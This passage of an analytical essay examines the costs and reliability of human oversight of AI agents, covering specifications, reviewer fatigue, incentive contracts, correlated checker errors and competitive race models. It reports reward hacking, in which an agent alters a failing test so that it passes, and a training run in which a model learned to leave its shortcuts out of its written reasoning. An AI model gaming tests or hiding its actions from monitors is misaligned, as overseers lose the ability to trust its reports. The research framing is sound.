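    for every whole number x:
        x occurs in B exactly as often
        as it occurs in A
```

The reviewer might spend ten minutes on the ten-line specification, at a cost of $10. If the agent later rewrites the routine 20 times to make it faster, reading every version would take 60 hours. Nobody has to read the new versions if the checker tests them against the specification, which stays the same. Delays are also shorter, because the checker can run at night and the agent doesn't have to wait for a person.

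The reviewer still has to decide whether the specification is right. Without the last three lines, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Without the fourth line, a routine that ran forever might pass too. Even the complete version allows a routine that takes a week to sort ten numbers, or one that sends a copy of the list to a stranger. Noticing a missing requirement is harder than reading the ones listed, so this method saves time and reduces delay but usually requires more skill.

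Sorting numbers is unusually easy to specify because everyone agrees what the result should be. Sorting a company's customers by surname requires someone to decide where Vincent van Gogh belongs, because a Dutch directory would list him under G and a Belgian one under V. A request to make the checkout page less confusing is even harder to specify, because the person who asked may recognise a good answer only when they see it. Other work depends on facts outside the computer. No proof can establish from a database alone that a man at a certain address is a combatant, or that a job applicant will do well.

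Most everyday work has no complete specification, and writing one would often take longer than checking the work. But a company can specify part of what it wants. It might require a proof that no change lets one customer read another's records, or that every payment leaves the accounts balanced. Such a proof wouldn't show that a change was worth making, but it would leave the reviewer less to check.

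### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics suits this method well because a conjecture is already close to a specification. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and included a version for the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes a researcher who had worked on the conjecture for years as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result also has a Lean proof.

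To rely on such a proof, a specialist has to confirm that the statement in Lean expresses the conjecture, which is far less work than following the argument. This way, people can know a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. The committee added this human step while checking proofs was becoming easier. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions by November 2026, so watching all the videos would take about 280 hours if each lasted ten minutes.

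Whether a reviewer needs to understand the work depends on the decision. A Lean proof is enough to establish that a theorem is true, but someone who wants to know whether the theorem matters, or whether its method would solve another problem, needs to understand the proof or find someone who does. The software company can deploy the sorting routine without anyone reading it. But an engineer who later has to change how it works may need to do the three hours of reading that the company skipped, unless the agent makes that change too.

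### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a reviewer can read it. Suppose the software company asks its agent to fix a failing test, and the agent alters the test so that it always passes. A reviewer might need 20 minutes to discover this from the code, but only a few seconds if the agent wrote beforehand that changing the test would be easier than fixing the fault. When a model uses such a shortcut to get a good score in training without doing the task properly, researchers call it reward hacking.

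Readable reasoning can save reviewers time. Reading it takes less skill than inferring a motive from the code, and it can let a reviewer stop the agent before it acts. But this works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. If developers penalise a model for reasoning about shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them while continuing to take them.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, gives an example from a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty had accidentally reached the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%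 at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The combined effect is worse than it appears from any one of these figures. If the features of the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who relied on the model's reasoning would have thought it was behaving slightly better when it was cheating more.

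This was one small run, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. The explanation is still convincing because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding that penalty may not be enough. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. A model with that ability could leave a shortcut out of its reasoning even if nobody had trained it to. The software company can read its agent's reasoning with little effort, but it has to rely on the developer to tell it how the model was trained and whether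 the reasoning can be trusted.

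## Whether cheap oversight still catches errors

A review can become cheaper because the reviewer finds the same faults with less work, or because the reviewer has stopped looking for them. A company's accounts show a saving in both cases. Critics of cheap oversight expect much of the saving to come from reviewers who no longer look, which would leave errors in the product even though a person is still assigned to review it.

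This objection concerns *d*, the break-even rule's term for the chance that a reviewer catches a serious error. The software company's $9 review costs more than it saves if reviewers catch fewer than 45% of these errors.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias can mislead even experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They were normally right about 80% of the time, but when the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but they still made more errors when the suggestion was wrong.

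Approval fatigue sets in when a person has approved dozens of harmless requests and stops reading them closely. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject 3% of all prompts. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but testers late in a session seem to have been hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than ordinary users are to reject prompts in general.

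Asking people fewer questions should reduce approval fatigue. It helps less with automation bias, because one convincing but wrong suggestion can mislead even a reviewer who isn't tired.

Deferring to a machine can also be a rational way to save effort. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer if

AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − (effort ÷ stake)

where the stake is how much better off the person is with a right answer than with a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time. If working out the answer takes $2 of effort and the stake is $10, the reviewer accepts any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, and so defers to a less accurate machine. If a better tool cuts the effort to 50 cents, the threshold rises to 85% and the reviewer does the work. So cheaper review can make people more careful,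 provided that the tool makes checking easier and not just approving.

### How overseeing may wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. People who hand work to an agent get less practice in the judgement they need to review it. They also lose track of what is happening when they watch the work instead of doing it, yet they must be ready to step in at a rare and critical moment. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a machine that works better leaves its operator less prepared for when it fails.

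Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries, which make the next review even weaker. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they treat approval as a measure of good work.

The loop is a prediction, and much of the evidence for lasting damage is indirect, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well the same reviewers catch errors over months of overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions,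 and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured which errors people catch in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 participants six short Python tasks to complete with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a fault that the check missed. They warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

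One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of that checking could not have exposed the fault.

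| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the fault as a result | 26 |

They fixed two more faults by other routes. The largest loss came when people checked only in a general way, such as by asking the agent to look over its own code. This suggests that a tool that points out untested requirements might help more than a reminder to pay attention, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test such a tool.

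Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the extra time went on the repair itself. They were nearly as confident in the failed reviews, so a manager who tracked only speed and confidence would see nothing wrong with them. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves about a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

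A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a failed check, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The study also gives some evidence that people can adapt. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often in the second half, but they targeted their checks better. A single session can't show what happens over months. The 39% figure also won't carry over to other work, because the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and some participants said the tasks felt unimportant.

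### When a person makes the result worse

Experiments on many other tasks show that adding a person to an AI system often lowers its accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

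People and AI together beat either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They judged only 55% of possibly fake hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

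This pattern might have been specific to older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update of the 2024 analysis by the same three researchers, found much the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the original. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the update's searching, reading and data extraction, with small human audits.

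Much of the trouble may lie in how researchers set up these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions with feedback on whether people's answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain. No study varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. The pattern does fit the improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after showing people their results.

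Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight. These experiments mostly count every case equally, but a reviewer who spoils a few routine decisions and stops one disaster may be well worth having. Less reviewing also doesn't always mean catching less. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening detected more cancers with 44% less reading. Still, the experiments show that a company can't assume a human reviewer will improve on the agent's decisions. Reviewers who are less accurate than the agent need a way to know when it is wrong.

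### Why attention can cost more as AI improves

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*), argues that the less often an AI fails, the more an employer has to pay reviewers to make an effort, because a reviewer who makes none is almost always right anyway.

Take a reviewer who earns a fee for each item and can only lose that fee, and only when a missed error surfaces. Checking an item properly costs the reviewer $2 of effort and catches any error. If the fee is *F* and the error rate is *p*, a reviewer who checks ends up with *F* − $2. One who approves without looking keeps the fee unless there was an error, and so expects *F*(1 − *p*). Checking is worth the effort only if

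*F* ≥ $2 ÷ *p*

The fee must be at least $20 when one item in 10 is wrong, $200 when one in 100 is, and $2,000 when one in 1,000 is. If checking catches only 60% of errors, the $200 fee rises to $333. At an error rate of 1%, the software company would have to pay hundreds of dollars for a review worth $12 to it. Most of the fee would be a windfall for the reviewer, who still does only $2 of work, but the company would still have to pay it.

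The problem extends beyond this kind of contract. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, as with spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate *p* falls. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed grows at least as fast as 1 ÷ *p*. For more elaborate schemes, the proven minimum grows much more slowly. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, that minimum only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, so a clever contract might avoid the worst of the increase.

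An employer can also threaten to dismiss a reviewer, and losing a good job is a larger penalty than losing a fee. Many people also check carefully because they take pride in it. But missed errors are a poor basis for dismissal, because honest reviewers miss some too. Someone who studies 24 changes a day, 1% of which contain errors, and misses 40% of those errors will let one through about every ten working days.

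There is some experimental evidence that people check better AI less carefully. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed alert and improved. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the recruiters with the better AI also performed worse. Wharton's possible responses to this paradox include preferring less reliable AI, delaying the use of AI, and accepting occasional failures. Less reliable AI would make results worse if it added more errors than reviewers caught by staying alert.

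### Paying for caught errors and planting test errors

The result changes if the company pays reviewers for the errors they catch. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of $200 for each error caught makes $2 of effort per item worthwhile. The company pays the bonus on only ten items in 1,000, which costs $2,000, whereas paying the same $200 as a fee on every item would cost $200,000.

The average cost of attention then stays at $2 a review, however rare errors become. But the reviewer's income becomes unpredictable. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who studies 24 changes a day finds an error about every 42 working days, and may want extra pay for the uncertainty. Reviewers also gain from raising false alarms unless somebody checks their claims.

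Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a $40 bonus justifies $2 of effort per item. The reviewer's incentive then doesn't depend on how often the AI itself makes mistakes, provided that reviewers cannot tell a planted error from a real one without doing the check.

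| Agent's error rate | Fee needed if a missed error forfeits it | Bonus per real error caught | Bonus per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 1% | $200 | $200 | $40 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $40 |
| **Average paid per review** | the whole fee | $2 | $2 |

Airport baggage screening has long used planted errors. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener finds out at once whether they missed it. The added images also make threats less rare. Rarity weakens detection even when nobody's pay depends on it. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in 100 did.

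Suppose the $9 that the software company spends on each review covers the reviewer's time but not close attention, which costs another $2 in bonuses. For every 1,000 real changes, the company adds about 53 with planted errors, each of which costs $5 to prepare and $11 to review. The total is about $11.85 per real change, just under the $12 that a review is worth to the company. The company must also make sure no planted error ever goes live.

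### Errors that the checker shares

A company might use a second AI as the checker to avoid lapses in human attention, but that AI may make the same mistakes as the agent. Two systems have correlated errors if one is more likely to fail on the cases where the other fails. This is likely when they learned from similar data, or when one is a copy of the other.

Suppose the agent makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 changes, and an AI checker catches 80% of the errors that engineers plant to test it. If the agent's own errors are no harder to catch than the planted ones, the checker catches 80 of them and misses 20.

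Now suppose that 40 of the 100 errors come from a false assumption that the agent and the checker share, such as that refunds don't affect a balance. The checker catches none of those 40 and 80% of the other 60, so it finds 48 errors and misses 52. The company sees only the 48 and assumes the checker catches 80% of all errors, so it concludes that there were 60 errors and that 12 remain.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
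|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the checker catches | 80 | 48 |
| Errors the company thinks remain | 20 | 12 |
| Errors that actually remain | 20 | 52 |

The company thinks it is safer when the errors are correlated than when they are independent, but it is much less safe. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot would reduce the remaining errors only from 52 to about 42, while a person who catches 60% of any kind of error would reduce them to about 21. The reviewer prevents 31 errors here, compared with 12 when the errors are independent, although the checker's test score is the same in both cases.

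People can share an AI's errors too. One cause is automation bias, which makes a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first more likely to repeat its mistakes. Another is that some cases are hard for everyone. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands that testers saw. The testers blocked six of those, but would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's.

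Catching an error helps only if someone acts on it. In 31% of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the fault. They recommend independent judges that read the evidence the agents ignored.

### What friction and rotation cost

Deliberate friction makes a person think at a chosen point. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory. They also want friction before small deviations grow into serious failures, and they warn that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

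If recording a view takes one minute, it costs the software company $1. Doing this for every change would raise the cost per change from $11.85 to $12.85, and the company would drop the review. Doing it only for the 100 riskiest of its 1,000 daily changes would add an average of ten cents per change. Mitchell and colleagues admit that people may dislike systems that prevent overreliance, so a company may also have to resist complaints.

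Rotation moves reviewers to other work before their attention fades. If a reviewer changes tasks every hour and loses five minutes each time, a $9 review costs about $9.80. Rotation can cost far more if it also has to preserve people's ability to work unaided, because they must then do some of the work without AI. In the model from *The Institutional Window* (2026), people must handle a larger share of cases themselves as the AI becomes more reliable, and for radiologists that share exceeds nine in ten.

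The company cannot afford all of this on every change, but it can where errors are concentrated. In the earlier example, the 100 riskiest changes contained six of the day's ten serious errors. Reviewing one of those changes is worth $72 to the company, which easily covers the added cost of friction, rotation and bonuses. Reviewers also have more reason to look when about one change in 17 contains an error than when one in 100 does. Wharton similarly recommends AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to direct their effort. Auditors who randomly check the remaining 900 changes need planted errors most, because those changes contain only four serious errors.

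Planted errors also let a company measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed one with a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better. Reviewers who fear for their jobs have a strong incentive to learn what planted errors look like.

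### Telling a cheaper review from an emptier one

An approval is informative only if the reviewer would have been less likely to give it to faulty work. If reviewers reject 5% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones, their decisions reveal nothing, however long they take. A company can therefore test a new kind of review against the old one:

1. Collect errors that the agent really made and that people found without AI help, and add some planted ones.
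2. Mix them with sound changes and assign them at random to the old review or the new one, without telling reviewers which changes are tests.
3. Count the faulty changes that reviewers stop in time, the sound changes they reject, and the full cost.
4. Report separately the cases in which the AI's advice to the reviewer was wrong or missing.

The new review is cheaper, rather than just weaker, if it costs less and still stops about as many faulty changes, including those on which the AI gave bad advice. The company should decide in advance how large a fall in the number stopped it would accept. If the old review stops 60% of faulty changes, the company needs about 300 faulty changes in each group for a good chance of ruling out a fall of ten percentage points.

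It matters that the test uses errors people found without AI help, because planted errors may miss a blind spot that the agent and its checker share. Reporting the bad-advice cases separately matters because overall accuracy can hide a loss, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers corrected far fewer of its mistakes. A company would also have to repeat the test as its reviewers and agents change, since the quotations that helped novice raters in Jain and colleagues' study stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

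## What competition does to a small remaining cost

Even a review that passes such a test has a remaining cost, which is what oversight still costs after every available saving. Writers such as Hendrycks and Critch expect competition to eliminate the human step because of that cost. They may be right that this would happen eventually. If it takes ten years, companies and governments have little time to prepare, but if it takes 500, nearly everything else about the market will have changed first.

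### Two kinds of firm

Suppose that two kinds of firm each hold half of a market. Overseeing firms pay people to check their AI's work, and they grow at a rate *g*. Their rivals skip the checks and grow at *g* + *s*. After *t* years,

overseeing firms' share ÷ rivals' share = e^(−*st*)

The common growth rate *g* cancels out, so only the gap *s* matters. The ratio starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially. When the overseeing firms hold 1% of the market, it is 1/99, which happens after

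*t* = ln(99) ÷ *s* ≈ 4.6 ÷ *s*

| Yearly growth gap | Years until overseeing firms hold 10% | Years until they hold 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 4 | 9 |
| 5 points | 44 | 92 |
| 1 point | 220 | 460 |

The share never reaches zero, and the overseeing firms may grow the whole time, only more slowly than their rivals.

Stock trading has come close to a 50-point gap. In this model, the New York Stock Exchange's fall from 79% to 25% of trading in its own listed stocks corresponds to a gap of about 51 points a year. Regulation and the exchange's own automation also contributed to the fall, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of keeping people involved.

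Most oversight costs far less than that, and a firm may recover some or all of the cost. A simple way to write the gap is

*s* = *k* × (*c* − *b* − *v*)

where *c* is the cost of oversight, *b* the losses that oversight spares the firm and *v* the extra that customers pay for reviewed work, all as shares of revenue. The factor *k* is how much growth a firm loses for each point of revenue it gives up. If *b* and *v* together exceed *c*, the gap changes sign and the overseeing firms take over the market instead.

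Suppose the software company earns $200 from each change, customers pay nothing extra for review, and *k* is 1. With the error rates and losses from the break-even rule, the outcomes are:

| Serious errors | Cost of a review | Loss it spares the company | Net cost as a share of revenue | Overseeing firms' share, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 | $12 | 9% | Falls to 1% in 51 years |
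| 1% | $9 | $12 | −1.5% | Rises to 99% in 306 years |
| 0.1% | $9 | $1.20 | 3.9% | Falls to 1% in 118 years |

Faster growth shortens all of these times. If rivals grow at 10% a year and overseeing firms at 9%, the fall to 1% takes 460 years, during which the rivals double about 66 times. If AI made every firm grow ten times as fast, the gap in growth rates would be ten percentage points and the fall would take 46 years. If the rivals doubled every month and overseeing firms still grew nine-tenths as fast, it would take five and a half years.

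Managers can also copy a rival that has no reviewers before they lose customers to it. Suppose an overseeing firm has a 10% chance each year of dropping its reviewers when all the firms around it have none, and a proportionally smaller chance when fewer of them do. A one-point growth gap then has the same effect as an 11-point gap, which shortens 460 years to 42. Firms can also copy each other in adding reviewers, for example after an accident that frightens the whole industry.

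The argument that any cost is eventually fatal also assumes that the gap doesn't close. If the gap starts at five points and engineers halve it every five years, the overseeing firms' share never falls below 41%, because the disadvantages of all future years add up to a finite total. If it starts at 50 points, the same rate of improvement leaves them with less than 3% of the market. But if a task still takes a human an hour while everything else speeds up, the disadvantage grows, as the Amdahl example showed. Overseeing firms therefore keep a lasting share only if the cost of oversight falls faster than competition accelerates.

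### How harshly markets select

Existing firms differ in productivity by much more than the cost of a few reviewers. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio was more than five to one. These differences could not exist if competition quickly removed firms with slightly higher costs.

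The comparison needs care because researchers usually have to measure output by revenue, which can make a plant look productive when it faces little competition and charges high prices. They may also miss differences in the quality of materials or labour. Selection clearly does happen, since Syverson found that more productive firms were more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry studied.

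A firm's lead or lag also fades. In the studies Syverson surveys, a producer typically keeps 60% to 80% of its relative productivity from one year to the next. If that pattern continues, half of a lead disappears within roughly one and a half to three years. A reviewer's salary recurs every year, so it could matter more in the long run than a much larger but temporary lead. In the short run, though, many firms with human reviewers would outgrow their rivals for unrelated reasons, and managers would struggle to see what the reviewers were costing.

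In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found only a weak relationship between productivity and growth among manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Industries became more productive mostly because individual firms improved, and much less because efficient firms took business from inefficient ones, although this selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. The weak relationship means that *k* is small in the model above. If it were 0.2 instead of 1, the software companies that pay $30 for a review would take 255 years instead of 51 to fall to 1% of their market.

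Inefficiency still hurts a firm, mostly by lowering its profit. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi, 2010) found that differences in efficiency among Italian and French industrial firms led mainly to lasting differences in profitability, and had a much weaker link with growth, if any. A company could therefore keep its reviewers for a long time if its owners accepted a lower return. But shareholders who compare its profits with a rival's may not accept that, and they can replace the managers before competition shrinks the firm.

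*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that relative fitness explained only a modest part of the variation in exits among new US firms, even though new firms might face harsher selection. Selection had more influence in services, low-tech sectors and less concentrated industries.

These findings are less reassuring for oversight than they seem. Firms improve partly by copying what works elsewhere, and dropping reviewers is one of the easiest practices to copy. If managers watch one another closely, a market that rarely drives out inefficient firms can still lose most of its reviewers within a few years. Weak selection is strong evidence against the claim that a 1% cost quickly puts a firm out of business, but it is little help in predicting how long the firm will choose to pay that cost.

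Market power has a similarly mixed effect. A company with few competitors and a 30% profit margin can spend 1% of revenue on review and still keep a 29% margin. It can also skip review without losing many customers. Whether oversight survives therefore depends on what the company's managers want and what its owners and regulators demand.

Buyers who want assurance give a firm a more reliable reason to keep its reviewers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that the alignment tax, which they call a safety tax, can be zero or negative where only safe products sell. Their example is driverless cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed. Even if only a tenth of customers insist on reviewed work and can verify that they are getting it, the overseeing firms' share stops falling at about 10%. With a five-point gap, it takes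 44 years to reach that level.

### Whether AI-run competition would remove the slack

Haltiwanger and Wolf list several reasons why the most productive firm doesn't take over its industry. Its extra sales may bring less and less profit. Hiring, investing, and entering or leaving a market are slow and costly. Distortions, such as a tax that favours some firms, can also protect less productive ones.

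AI's main effect would probably be to speed up adjustment. A company that runs on AI agents can expand by renting computing power instead of recruiting and training people. Its competitors can copy its successful methods overnight. Customers' agents could compare every supplier's price each morning, so firms could rely less on customers staying out of habit.

AI might also remove much of the difference in productivity between firms, which now obscures the cost of oversight. When one plant gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as another, an extra 1% spent on oversight is hard to notice. If all the firms in an industry rented the same few models, and those models managed them equally well, that 1% could become the largest difference left between them.

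Past experience with computers suggests that faster technology doesn't by itself make markets harsher. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that employment at US firms had become less responsive to productivity in recent decades, even though the shocks firms faced had become more varied. The 2018 version reported that young high-tech firms after 2000 were only half to two thirds as responsive as at the peak in the 1990s. Selection among firms therefore weakened in the same decades that information became much cheaper.

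Earlier software could inform a decision to expand, but AI agents can also make that decision and carry it out. They can't remove the other kinds of slack as easily. A hospital still serves the people who live nearby, and a licence requirement applies however quickly an unlicensed competitor could grow. The slack seems most likely to disappear in digital services that customers buy mainly on price, where an hour of human work also causes the most delay.

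### Disasters that come too rarely to teach

The losses that oversight prevents give firms a reason to keep it only if they notice those losses. Suppose that firms without reviewers grow five percentage points faster per year, but each has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a disaster. On average, the disasters cancel only one point of the advantage. After ten years, about 90% of these firms have had no disaster, and the survivors have grown about 65% larger relative to the firms that kept their reviewers. The survivors' managers would reasonably think that going without reviewers was the right decision.

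Firms can learn from other firms' disasters if these happen often enough. In an industry with 100 careless firms, one would collapse in an average year, and the others could learn from it. With only three such firms, a collapse would happen about once every 33 years. An insurer that estimated the risk in advance and charged for it would give firms a reason to act sooner.

If a disaster also destroys the careful firms, selection won't favor oversight however long we wait, because those firms lose as much as their rivals. Disasters are of this kind in most models of races to build powerful AI.

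People may respond more to their competitors than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but added to the chance of a setback for anyone who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

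The participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these last two patterns in exploratory analyses, after their original hypotheses failed, so both patterns still need confirmation. Because a setback could come only at the end of a race, the experiment also can't show whether people become more careful after several setbacks.

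### A race in which cheaper safety always helps

A slightly slower firm may lose the whole prize in a race, whereas in an ordinary market it loses only a few customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1 (*s* no longer stands for a growth gap here). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

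All the teams have the same level of enmity, *e*, and a team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, it has made its own victory more dangerous, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

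*s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, both teams choose half of full safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Now suppose engineers halve the points a team gives up for safety. This halves the loss relative to the range of capabilities, just as doubling *µ* would. The risk falls from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk always falls as *µ* rises, whatever the teams know about one another, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when safety takes fewer points.

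This is the most favourable result for people who want to make oversight cheap. It assumes that the danger comes only from the level of safety a team chooses, so a team can't respond to better safety methods by building something more dangerous.

### A race in which cheaper safety can backfire

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows that response. Two states compete to use a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise over time. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology safely.

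In one example, Stafford and colleagues start with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. Losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time the leader uses it, and they vary the risk of the most powerful version. They found the thresholds to be about 17% and 20%. The last column below follows from the other values in their example.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
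|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; both use the powerful one if tied | 9% |
| 15% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | 16% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

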